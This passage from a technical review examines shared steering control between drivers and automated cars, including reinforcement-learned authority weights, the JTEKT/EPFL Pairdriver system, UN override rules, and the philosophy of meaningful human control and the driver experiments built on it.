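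The driver and automation can be in conflict even when the competitive cost is zero. In the simplified obstacle game, both have a cost of 0.50 in the Nash solution, so the competitive cost is zero although they are deadlocked. The cooperative cost is the better sign of agreement, and it falls from 0.50 to 0.06 when the automation adopts the driver's target. Izadi and Ghasemi's description of the map is confusing because it puts the highest cooperative cost where both parties choose the same side, while their formula should give a low cost there.

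### Training the automation to change its weights

The map shows which weights would suit a given driver, and a reinforcement learner finds them. The learner uses deep deterministic policy gradient, which suits actions that can take any value in a range. It has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the state of the wheel and the car, along with the stiffness and damping of the driver and the automation, and outputs values for w_R and w_L. The critic estimates the long-term reward of that choice. During training, the program adds random noise to the actor's choices so that it tries new ones, stores the results, and improves both networks using random samples of them.

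The reward is highest when the cooperative cost, the competitive cost and the differential torque are all small. The formula multiplies each cost by 100 and leaves the torque unscaled. The program holds each set of weights for 200 time steps, or 0.4 seconds, and averages the reward over that period.

The networks stop changing when training ends, so on the road the automation would respond to a new driver using what it had already learned and would not learn that driver's habits. The method also treats the driver's weights as fixed and adjusts only the automation's. It is therefore a narrow version of a convention, which in principle develops as both parties adapt to each other.

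### Simulated results with equal and unequal impedance

Izadi and Ghasemi first ran the simulation without the learner, with a driver who had decided to pass to the right. With equal impedance, an automation that preferred the left again produced deadlock. An undecided automation kept the car from reaching the right-hand path, and the driver and automation still pulled against each other. When the automation also preferred the right, the differential torque was much smaller.

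When the automation's impedance was a tenth of the driver's, the car stayed close to the driver's path with little torque, whatever the automation preferred. When the automation's impedance was ten times the driver's, the car stayed close to the automation's path, and opposite preferences caused high torque. Izadi and Ghasemi say that high impedance keeps the car safe in this case, but that holds only if the automation has chosen a safe path. By the formula for the blended path, a very stiff but undecided automation would keep the car near the obstacle.

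In the first demonstration of the learner, the driver gave a weight of 0.8 to the left and 0.2 to the right, and the automation started with the opposite preference and equal impedance. As the car approached the obstacle, the learner changed the automation's weights. The differential torque fell to about zero, and the car avoided the obstacle.

The researchers then compared the learner with constant weights and with a simple rule based on torque. The rule set the automation's weight for the right-hand path to

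w_R = 1 − [3·|τ_T|] / 6

for differential torques below 2 newton-metres, and to zero above that. The square brackets mean rounding to a whole number, so the weight changes in steps. At 1 newton-metre, the automation is undecided. With equal or high automation impedance, the learner greatly reduced the differential torque during the change of path. With low impedance, where there was little torque to remove, it brought the car closer to the reference path. Izadi and Ghasemi conclude that the learner improved cooperation at all three levels.

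The rule is a weak baseline because it doesn't store its last decision. Once the automation gives way and the torque falls, the formula raises w_R again and restores the original preference. The rule also doesn't use the direction of the torque, so it would respond the same way if the driver were pushing towards the automation's side. Comparison with a rule that did both would show more clearly what reinforcement learning adds.

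No human drivers took part in these simulations, and Izadi and Ghasemi leave tests with people for future work. Izadi states that the design assumes the driver's impedance and preferred path are known. The learner therefore determines how the automation should respond to the driver's preference once that preference is known.

### Inferring the driver's intended path

The torque law offers one way to estimate the driver's intended angle. When the wheel is at rest, it gives

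θ_H = θ + τ_H / K_H

Yeravdekar proposes using this relationship with a torque sensor and a continuously updated estimate of the driver's impedance. But even an accurate intended angle can give a planner the wrong target if the driver is compensating for the automation. In the Nash solution of the obstacle game, the driver aims for 1 radian to get the wheel to 0.5 radians. A planner that used 1 radian as its target would steer twice as far as the driver wanted.

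Izadi and Ghasemi plan to estimate the driver's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that best explain a person's behaviour. For example, if a driver passes 1.8 metres to the right of an obstacle and the reference paths are three metres to either side, the formula for the blended path gives w_R = 0.8. However, the driver may be fully committed to the right and consider 1.8 metres enough. The method would then treat a preference for a tighter path as partial indecision. More examples of the driver's behaviour would help, especially around obstacles of different sizes, but they take time to collect.

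Some of this learning can happen before the conflict. *CoCoVeIA*, a follow-up project at UPHF, LAMIH's university, includes 2023 research on learning drivers' preferences from labelled examples to improve driver assistance. Like a reference path fitted to a driver in advance, such preferences can show how much room a driver usually leaves. They are less useful for predicting which side the driver will choose this time, because that may depend on something only the driver has seen.

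The automation has to estimate that choice during the manoeuvre. The probability-based method by Ascencio Trejo and colleagues could do this if its strategies included at least one for each side of the obstacle. Suppose both sides are equally likely at first, and a driver who means to pass on the right is three times as likely to turn the wheel slightly to the right as one who means to pass on the left. One such turn raises the probability of the right-hand path to 75%, a second to 90% and a third to 96%.

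Those figures assume that each turn is independent evidence, but successive readings from one steering movement largely repeat each other, so a real system would take longer to reach the same confidence. The car in Izadi and Ghasemi's simulations travels at 20 metres per second, so every half-second of waiting brings it ten metres closer to the obstacle.

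## Systems that combine both methods, and the rules on overriding them

The automation can yield at the wheel quickly, but changing the path takes longer because the car has to move before the driver's intent is clear. A system that does both can first resist the driver's steering less, then replan the path.

Engineers at JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems, and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, built a system that combines both methods and tried it in a car. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) divides the system into three functions, all of which are involved in a single lane change. Interaction lets the driver and the automation steer at the same time, arbitration sets how firmly the automation responds to the driver, and inclusion brings the driver's intent into the planned path.

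### Interaction: steering without switching off

Suppose the car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in the middle lane of a straight road, and the driver wants to move one lane to the right. Nakade and colleagues explain that in ordinary lane centring, the motor resists the driver's push as a disturbance to the angle it is holding. Car makers have to keep the motor's stiffness low for drivers to be able to steer at all, so many cars follow curves poorly.

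The JTEKT and EPFL system avoids this trade-off with a simulated steering wheel. A sensor measures the driver's torque, and the software calculates how far that torque would turn the simulated wheel against a spring and damper. It then adds this deviation, θ_m, to the automation's intended angle and sends the sum to the motor:

θ_command = θ_A + θ_m

The real motor can now be very stiff, so it tracks the commanded angle closely, while the driver feels only the simulated spring. If the motor tracks perfectly, the wheel-angle equation still applies, with the spring's stiffness as K_A. The pull of the tyres drops out of the equation because the motor supplies whatever torque they require.

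JTEKT calls the technology Pairdriver. In *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023) demonstrate interaction on its own. On a winding road, the driver of a test car steered round roadworks for about six seconds while the automation stayed active, and felt a small torque towards the planned path. If a driver lets go partway through such a manoeuvre, the car automatically returns to that path. Shoji and colleagues leave it to higher-level software to make the return safe.

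### Arbitration: how hard the automation resists

Arbitration changes the stiffness of the simulated spring according to how stiffly the driver seems to be holding the wheel:

K_A = K_0 − κ·K_H

K_0 is the automation's normal stiffness, K_H is the estimate of the driver's, and κ sets the type of interaction. Damping follows the same rule. When κ is zero, the automation's stiffness stays constant, which the researchers call co-activity. A positive κ gives collaboration, in which the automation softens as the driver stiffens. A negative κ gives competition, in which the automation stiffens as the driver does.

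Let K_0 be 3 newton-metres per radian, and suppose the driver aims for 0.5 radians to the right with a stiffness of 2. The automation's target is still straight ahead.

| Type of interaction | κ | K_A (N·m/rad) | Wheel angle (rad) | Driver's torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Co-activity | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Competition | −2 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

With κ at 1, the two stiffnesses always add up to K_0, so the driver's share of control rises in proportion to their stiffness until they have full control. With κ at −2, the wheel never gets more than a third of the way to the driver's target, however stiff the driver becomes.

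The rule is simpler than the predictive controllers that Izadi and colleagues designed, and it doesn't need a grip sensor. However, it requires an estimate of the driver's stiffness, and torque alone is not enough to distinguish stiffness from intent. Nakade and colleagues therefore assume that the driver's goal is the centre of the lane plus a correction calculated from the torque. With their published settings, a steady push of one newton-metre counts as about five degrees of intended steering, whether the driver's arms are tense or relaxed.

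The resulting estimates are rough. On a test bench with a motor in place of the driver, the system underestimated the goal during steady steering and therefore overestimated the stiffness. This makes the automation yield too much in collaboration and resist too much in competition. The researchers have not verified that the estimates match what real drivers' arms do, and say that the method only approximates how strongly the driver is steering. In a later thesis, *Haptics based collaborative steering control in automated driving environments*, Nakade (2023) replaced the rule with a predictive controller and estimated goal and stiffness together in real time, still without extra sensors.

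### Inclusion: moving the planned path

Without inclusion, the driver in the example would have to keep pushing for as long as they stayed in the right-hand lane. The planner therefore estimates where the driver wants the car to be. Benloucif and colleagues' planner started from the torque, but this one starts from the wheel deviation because that makes the estimate less sensitive to model errors.

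In collaboration, the wheel is 0.33 radians from the automation's angle. Given the test car's published dimensions and tyre values, this difference turns the car at about 0.1 radians per second. The planner projects the turn one second ahead, which would carry the car another 0.83 metres to the right. If the car is already 1 metre to the right of its path, the driver's estimated target, d, is 1.83 metres.

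The planner then compares a set of candidate paths. Apart from terms for comfort and duration, the cost of a path that ends y metres to the right is

k_A·y² + k_H·(y − d)²

The first term penalises leaving the automation's original path, and the second penalises missing the driver's target. The supplement by Nakade and colleagues gives the weights as 1 and 50, so the driver's preference counts for far more once it reaches the planner. Suppose the only candidates are the centres of the two lanes, 3.5 metres apart. If we ignore comfort and duration, the right-hand lane has the lower total penalty once d passes about 1.8 metres, just over halfway. The driver has crossed that point, so the path moves to the right-hand lane. The motor now steers towards that lane, so the opposing torque fades and the driver can let go without being pulled back.

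Arbitration affects how soon the planner adapts the path. In co-activity, the same driver turns the wheel by only 0.2 radians, which adds half a metre to the estimate instead of 0.83, so the car has to be about 1.3 metres off its path before the planner adapts it. As the car moves right, the automation also starts to steer left, and the driver has to push harder to continue. In competition, this opposing steering can stop the lane change. When Nakade and colleagues set κ to −2 in the test car, the driver could not leave the planned path without reaching the limits of the steering system, and the deviation never became large enough for the planner to adapt the path.

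### Tests with five drivers

*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* found that few of these systems had reached real vehicles, so testing one in a real car is valuable in itself. Five experienced drivers aged 29 to 44 made double lane changes at 60 kilometres per hour, with 100 metres between changes. The car used high-precision satellite positioning. Each person drove twice in each of four modes, in random order. The modes were co-activity and collaboration, each with inclusion off or on.

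Unlike Izadi's 27-driver experiment, this design separates the two methods. The researchers measured steering effort the same way Huijsing did, and they measured smoothness by steering entropy, which is high when the wheel's movements are hard to predict from the moments before. Effort differed significantly between the modes (p < 0.001). It was lowest when both functions were on, and switching on inclusion reduced it the most. Arbitration mainly affected smoothness. Average entropy was lower in collaboration than in co-activity, with or without inclusion, and lowest with both functions on.

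The effort result matches the wheel-angle equation's prediction. The smoothness result is less certain because four modes allow six pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.008. The full system was smoother than co-activity alone (p < 0.04) and inclusion alone (p < 0.02).

Nakade and colleagues also suggest that a wide range of drivers would accept the modes with inclusion, because drivers differed less from one another in those modes. But they didn't measure acceptance, and they recommend a larger study. The course was straight and the drivers had been asked to make the manoeuvre, so the results don't show how the system would treat a sudden swerve or a push the driver did not intend.

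### Authority at two levels

In *A cascade steering shared controller with dual-level dynamic authority* (2020), Marcano, Díaz and colleagues also divide the problem between the wheel and the manoeuvre, but they adjust authority at both levels and do not change the path. At the wheel, a predictive lane-keeping controller supplies guidance torque, and a second controller adds stiffness around the first controller's recommended angle. This stiffness is the level of haptic authority from the Delft architecture.

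Raising the stiffness made the system unstable. When drivers overtook another car and then released the wheel, their own car oscillated at every added stiffness the researchers tried. The researchers stopped the oscillation by raising the damping in proportion to the square root of the total stiffness. At their highest setting, which raised the stiffness from 3 to 23, the damping has to be about 2.8 times its normal value.

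The upper level uses fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "medium" instead of sharp thresholds, to set a number from 0 (manual) to 1 (automated). Its inputs are the car's distance from the right-hand lane, whether that distance is growing or shrinking, and whether the driver is applying torque. For example, if the car is close to the lane and the driver isn't applying torque, the automation steers. If the driver starts to apply torque, authority begins to shift to the driver, who steers alone once the car is far to the left.

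One driver tested this in a simulator by overtaking a slower car at 10 metres per second. The researchers compared four ways of handing over control:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Automation stays fully on | Most effort, smoothest steering |
| Switches off above 4 N·m and back on during the return | Less effort, largest jolts |
| The same switch with a two-second filter | Smoother return, but no smoother departure |
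| Fuzzy rules | Slightly more effort than switching, nearly as smooth as staying on |

The fuzzy rules gave the best compromise, but the test used one driver and three runs per method, so it does not show how drivers in general would respond.

The system suits overtaking because the driver is expected to return to the right-hand lane. The automation's reference appears to stay in that lane throughout, so a driver who wanted to remain on the left would get no help there. In the JTEKT and EPFL system, the automation would adopt the left lane and keep the car in it. The rules also require manual control when the car is a medium distance from its lane and moving further away, even if the driver applies no torque. That makes sense during overtaking, but it would also withdraw help from a driver who had let the car drift.

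### Who chooses the type of interaction

These systems all rely on other components to determine when the driver should prevail. Nakade and colleagues assume that a higher-level controller, which is outside the scope of their work, uses information about the driver, the road and the traffic to choose between collaboration, co-activity and competition. Shoji and colleagues add a selector for manual, shared or automated steering and leave its setting to higher-level software. Marcano and colleagues assume that another module has already determined that the overtaking manoeuvre is safe.

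The choice matters more in a combined system because competition blocks the deviation that inclusion needs. The selector therefore determines both how heavy the wheel feels and whether the driver can change the plan at all. The path cost has no term for traffic, so something else has to stop the planner from adopting a lane that another car occupies. Competition could do that, and Nakade and colleagues propose high temporary resistance as a way to prevent collisions. But if the driver swerves round something the car's sensors have missed and the selector chooses competition, the driver can neither turn the wheel far enough nor change the plan.

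### What the UN rules require

Regulation settles part of this question for cars on sale. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, allows the driver to override any steering assistance at any time by deliberate action. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers partial automation. Its original text requires that the driver be able to override any steering assistance by steering, with no more than 50 newtons of effort.

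On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, 50 newtons at the rim is about 9.5 newton-metres. That is nearly fifty times the torque at which George and colleagues' system handed over control, but only about a seventh of what Bhardwaj and colleagues' motor could deliver. Designers can therefore vary the stiffness widely within the limit, but they can't let the automation overpower the driver, at least in a car with partial automation.

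After a steering override, the system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority, and it may let the driver make small corrections, such as steering round a pothole. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed assistance must not resume until the driver takes a separate action, but after the driver accelerates, it must resume. The rules set no such requirement for steering, so a car maker can keep lane centring on throughout or switch it off.

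Path adaptation faces more restrictions when it takes the car out of its lane. UNECE treats leaving the lane as a manoeuvre, and a driver-initiated assisted manoeuvre needs an explicit command. The car must be able to detect traffic in front, to the side and behind, and must not begin the manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision. It must also normally signal for at least three seconds before crossing the lane marking. A planner that changed lanes because the driver had pushed for a second would not meet these conditions without further checks, and it is doubtful whether a push would count as an explicit command.

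These provisions come from the version that took effect on 22 September 2024. A set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working party was reviewing more amendments in May 2026, including a further series. The listed changes to the original version did not include any to the paragraph on steering override. The version that applies depends on the approval a car maker seeks.

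### Lane centring that stays on

Cars already differ in what happens when the driver steers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, calls lane centring cooperative if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes four systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car. Tesla drivers then had to reactivate Autopilot. Super Cruise could resume automatically, but only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

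In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars between August 2023 and March 2024. They showed each owner a film of a car like their own, with the automation on, in three situations: on a clear road, passing a pickup and trailer that kept close to the lane line, and passing the same pickup after it had swerved in and out of its lane. Owners then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would have their hands on the wheel.

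In all three situations, owners of cooperative systems were more likely than other owners to say they would steer to one side, by 36% on the clear road, 26% beside the steady pickup and 29% beside the swerving one. They were also less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the pickup, by 40% when it was steady and 48% when it swerved, but the groups did not differ significantly on the clear road. The hands-free percentages look large partly because few owners in either group said they would drive that way. Beside the swerving pickup, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said they would, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners.

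Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. That would fit the results, but the survey can't establish the cause, because it recorded what people said they would do and they had chosen their own cars. The analysis adjusted for how often owners drove hands-free, or for how they would steer without the system, but other differences between Ford and Tesla buyers may remain. The survey also doesn't show which design leads to fewer crashes, and IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

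Most owners in each of the four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered. Many Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong about what their car would do, even though they used the system regularly. A driver who moves over to give a lorry more room may then relax, expecting the car to keep steering when it has stopped.

A system that stays on does not always give way easily. Mueller and colleagues report that some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them, though the survey did not cover how this affects willingness to steer. Some car makers have responded with resistance that is high when the driver first turns the wheel and drops rapidly as the driver keeps turning. This is a simple form of impedance modulation already in use on the road.

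## What meaningful human control requires, and how drivers experience it

Under the UN rules for partial automation, a driver must be able to override the steering. Philosophers who work on meaningful human control think this is not enough. The concept comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many people in that debate agreed that humans rather than computers should stay in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and began to apply it to cars.

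They argue that a person can take part in a process, and even affect its outcome, without having morally meaningful control over it. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options for that kind of control. Other people have influence but don't understand what the machine can do, or can't respond properly in the circumstances. A driver who holds the wheel but assumes the car has detected every obstacle is in much the same position.

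### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia of going outside may see a good reason to help someone in the street but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

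The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system includes the driver, the car, and even the road and the traffic rules. Whether it meets the condition depends on how it would behave if the reasons or the facts were different. For example, a program that detects snow in the background may appear to tell wolves from huskies if only the wolves are in snow, but it would call a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that goes where the driver wants does not track the driver's reasons if it would have gone there whatever the driver wanted.

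The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person, who need not be the driver, must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how a car can fail this condition when the manufacturer and the driver each meet only half of it. The manufacturer knows the limits of its system but passes responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car, or their own ability to take over in time.

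A system can meet both conditions and still do harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. The weapon is under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is to blame.

### When a driver's reasons conflict

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons count, or whose, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how directly they influence what the system does. The most immediate, or proximal, reasons are intentions such as steering right or braking. More distant, or distal, reasons include the plan to get home safely, and beyond those are traffic laws and the values of a society. A single turn of the wheel can serve several of these reasons at once.

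In one of their examples, a driver called Lucy is steering her car home through thick fog. A wrecked car she hasn't seen is blocking her lane. Her immediate intention is to drive straight on, but she also wants to get home safely, and she can't do both. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck. If it had responded only to her steering, it would have followed her immediate intention and crashed.

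Lucy's car follows two rules. It acts on an immediate reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and it chooses the most immediate reason that passes this test. Lucy can therefore steer as she likes until doing so puts her safe arrival at risk. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as an illustration and accept that others might give more weight to the driver's freedom. In a companion story, a driver named John tries to pass the same wreck without helping. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals and pulls over, because it ranks the duty to rescue above his wishes. A partially automated car that did this would break the UN rule on overriding the steering.

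Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more meaningful human control. They apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time. The car could respond to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but it did not respond to his wish to arrive safely. Besides failing to recognise the lorry, it could not detect that he was unready to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop.

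The two rules work only if the car has the relevant information about the road, as it does in Lucy's case. If she instead swerved to avoid an unlit cyclist that the sensors had missed, her immediate intention would serve her more distant one, but a car following the same rules might treat the swerve as a threat to her safety and resist it.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are the considerations that actually count for or against an action. On that view, the wreck gives Lucy a reason to steer away even before she knows it is there, and the cyclist gives the car a reason to let her swerve. This clarifies what the car should respond to, but the car still has to detect it.

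Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider a related objection, that machines may not be intelligent enough to recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. They reply that the car does not have to do this alone, because the people in the system and the design of its surroundings can help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes, for instance, to keep cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists away from them.

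### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. The last column of the table shows how each property applies to Lucy's drive.

| Property | What it requires | In Lucy's drive |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Explicit limits on where the system can operate and where it ought to | The designers have decided whether the car may swerve by itself in fog |
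| Shared representations | Compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities | Lucy knows that the car may swerve, and the car allows for her not having seen the wreck |
| Ability and authority | Enough of both for people to act on their responsibility | Lucy can see the danger in time, and the steering lets her avoid it |
| Links to responsible people | Clear connections between the system's actions and the decisions of people who know they are responsible | An engineer approved the swerve knowing what was at stake, and a record shows this |

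Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that people should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver with final authority over a car may still be unable to control it, for example because they have lost track of the traffic or their driving skills have faded.

Time can also limit a driver's ability. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from automation. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 28 metres in 2 seconds and about 360 in 26. Even a steering wheel that works perfectly is little use to a driver who has too little time to take over. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic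 as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, argue that drivers who had no fair chance to do what was expected of them deserve less blame for a crash.

The links to responsible people have to work in both directions. People should know that they are responsible for morally important decisions when they make them, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the forward link. The backward link lets others trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it. The researchers also consider shared control a promising way to balance ability and authority, especially when a situation changes quickly and a person may need to intervene.

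### Twenty-four drivers and a silent failure

George and colleagues used the four properties to design an experiment on how drivers experience control. Their 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at TU Delft. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a rural road with one lane in each direction. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour, and they controlled only the steering. Other traffic travelled at 40, so participants had to overtake by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles. Each run covered about 1.4 kilometres in a little under two minutes.

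Each participant drove one manual run and then, in random order, four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel switched off the motor. The automation failed once in every automated run, without warning. Its path crossed a motorcyclist's, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the participant steered away. The motorcycle's position varied between runs. The researchers had told participants that the automation was still in development and could cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

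After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, covering whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether the two were working together, and how responsible, safe and trusting they felt. None of the statements covered the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes. At the end of the experiment, participants answered open questions in writing about good and bad moments.

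George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes, and the data supported four. In the table, a positive β means the measure was higher under traded control, and β is expressed in standard deviations of that measure.

| Measure | β | p | Prediction supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Highest steering torque | 0.57 | < 0.001 | Yes |
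| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | −0.35 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Torque conflict | −0.10 | 0.42 | No |
| Steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 | No |
| Jerk (abruptness of the car's movement) | −0.10 | 0.36 | No |
| Distance from the automation's path | −0.10 | 0.48 | No |

Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, needed less peak torque and left more time before a possible collision. They also made more takeovers, but the researchers counted takeovers differently in the two modes. In traded control, a takeover meant that the driver had switched off the motor. In shared control, one was counted each time the driver and the motor began to push against each other, so a driver who kept nudging the wheel could add several. The researchers also used different signals in each mode to decide when a driver had reacted. Peak torque and time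 to collision had the same definition in both modes, so they are the safer evidence in favour of shared control.

### Conflict and the feeling of being understood

The researchers had also predicted 15 relationships between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and confirmed only one. The more the driver's and the motor's torques conflicted, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). This result would pass a strict correction for 15 tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.003. Conflict had no significant relationship with drivers' understanding of the car (p = 0.20) or their sense of working together with it (p = 0.31).

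The written answers suggest why conflict felt like a lack of understanding. Participants felt understood when the wheel resisted little, when control passed to them as soon as they intervened, and when the car seemed to anticipate an overtaking manoeuvre. Strong resistance made them feel misunderstood. One participant also felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

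The car was actually following a recorded path with fixed settings, whatever the driver did. When it seemed to anticipate an overtaking manoeuvre, the recorded path happened to match what the driver wanted. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning alone may make drivers feel understood, even if the car does not adapt to them. This could make a car more pleasant to drive, but it could also mislead drivers into expecting the car to follow when they change their minds.

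Resistance also affected how well drivers understood the car. Gentle torque helped some drivers tell what it was about to do, while strong torque and unnecessary jerks felt intrusive. As the earlier calculation showed, a driver can feel a clear pull on the wheel and still not know what the automation intends.

### Slower reactions and a stronger feeling of control

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to give higher ratings for having enough control (β = 0.24, p = 0.01), the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. This result would not pass a strict correction for 15 tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

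Complacency is one possible explanation, since drivers who feel in control may watch less closely and react later. The researchers doubt this because shared control had both faster reactions and higher control ratings. But their statistical model already accounts for the difference between modes, so shared control could speed up reactions overall while, within each mode, the drivers who felt most in control still reacted slowest. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. The data cannot separate these explanations. Each rating also covered a whole run, whereas the reaction time came from a single event.

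In an exploratory analysis, more torque conflict under shared control was also unexpectedly associated with a stronger feeling of control (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). Conflict could therefore make drivers feel less understood and more in control at the same time. This is plausible because drivers who push against the motor and get their way have direct evidence that they can overrule it, which drivers who never disagree with the automation lack.

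However, this was one of many relationships that the researchers tested but had not predicted. They compared seven ratings with nine measures of behaviour, for the two modes together and separately. Leaving out the 15 predictions, that makes about 170 relationships, of which eight or nine would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if none were real. The paper reports about a dozen. George and colleagues present them as ideas for later experiments, and each could easily be a false alarm.

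Some of the other exploratory results are also hard to explain. Drivers who strayed further from the automation's path felt less in control (β = −0.19, p = 0.02) but trusted the car more (β = 0.24, p = 0.01). Under shared control, those who spent longer in the opposite lane felt more in control (β = 0.35, p = 0.01). Drivers felt safer when the driving was smoother (β = −0.22 for jerk, p = 0.01), which is easier to understand. The paper also describes a positive link between time to collision and feeling understood under traded control, but gives a negative slope (−0.25), so the direction is unclear.

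Participants rated shared control higher than traded control for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory too, though the written answers support some of them. Participants liked continuous access to the steering and being able to override the car easily. Under traded control, some found the changes of control abrupt and had to readjust after taking over. But in both modes, participants felt less in control when forces went against their intentions.

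### Feeling responsible

Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference in ratings. The researchers had predicted that drivers would feel more responsible when they took over more often or strayed further from the automation's path, but found no evidence of either. The instructions may have mattered more, since everyone knew from the start that they had to prevent crashes. George and colleagues are uneasy about this result because it suggests that telling people they are responsible is enough to make them feel it, even when the system limits what they can do.

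In their written answers, participants saw themselves as supervisors under traded control and as drivers under shared control. Distrust of the automation and dangerous moments such as overtaking made some feel more responsible, while straight roads and light traffic made some feel less responsible. Traded control could also reduce their sense of responsibility because they were not physically involved in the steering, as could shared control when the motor seemed to force them into a manoeuvre.

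The exploratory results point in a similar direction. Under traded control, drivers felt more responsible when their peak torque was higher (β = 0.24, p = 0.04) and less responsible when there was more conflict (β = −0.27, p = 0.03). Under shared control, they felt more responsible when they reacted more slowly (β = 0.18, p = 0.04). George and colleagues suggest that drivers may notice large or late interventions more than small ones. If so, a car that needs only slight corrections could weaken the driver's sense of responsibility, but making it need larger corrections would be dangerous.

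Suryana (2026) wrote a dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, and takes a stronger position in one of the propositions that go with it, stating that people keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. This would be hard to reconcile with making automated driving feel safe.

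Feeling responsible is also only part of the tracing condition. Someone must understand the system's limits, and others must be able to connect an outcome to the decisions behind it. George and colleagues' rating covered only the driver's awareness of being responsible, which belongs to the forward link. Suryana concludes that recordings of a driver's behaviour can show some aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing on their own. For example, a recording may show that a driver steered away from a motorcycle, but not whether the driver knew that the automation could fail to detect it.

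### Felt control and actual control

Drivers can feel more or less in control than they are. Traded control gave participants full steering authority as soon as they pushed hard enough, while under shared control the motor could keep pushing back. Yet participants felt more in control under shared control. They also reacted faster and left more time before a collision, so their ability to use their authority may have mattered more here than how much of it they had.

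Even so, drivers' ratings of whether they had enough control had no detectable relationship with time to collision (β = 0.03, p = 0.62), so they were a poor guide to how close each driver came to a crash. George and colleagues warn that drivers may report feeling in control when their actual ability or authority is limited.

The wheel-angle equation shows how this can happen. Suppose the driver and the automation both aim for 0.2 radians to the right, and the automation is ten times as stiff as the driver. The wheel settles at exactly 0.2, with no opposing torque, so the driver has every reason to feel in control. If the driver then aims for 0.2 radians to the left and the automation doesn't change its target, the wheel settles at

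θ = (1 × (−0.2) + 10 × 0.2) / (1 + 10) ≈ +0.16

The car still steers right, at four fifths of the original angle. The driver already had very little control while the two intents matched, but could not tell. Only a disagreement shows whether the car responds to the driver, so the tracking condition depends on what would happen if the driver's reasons were different.

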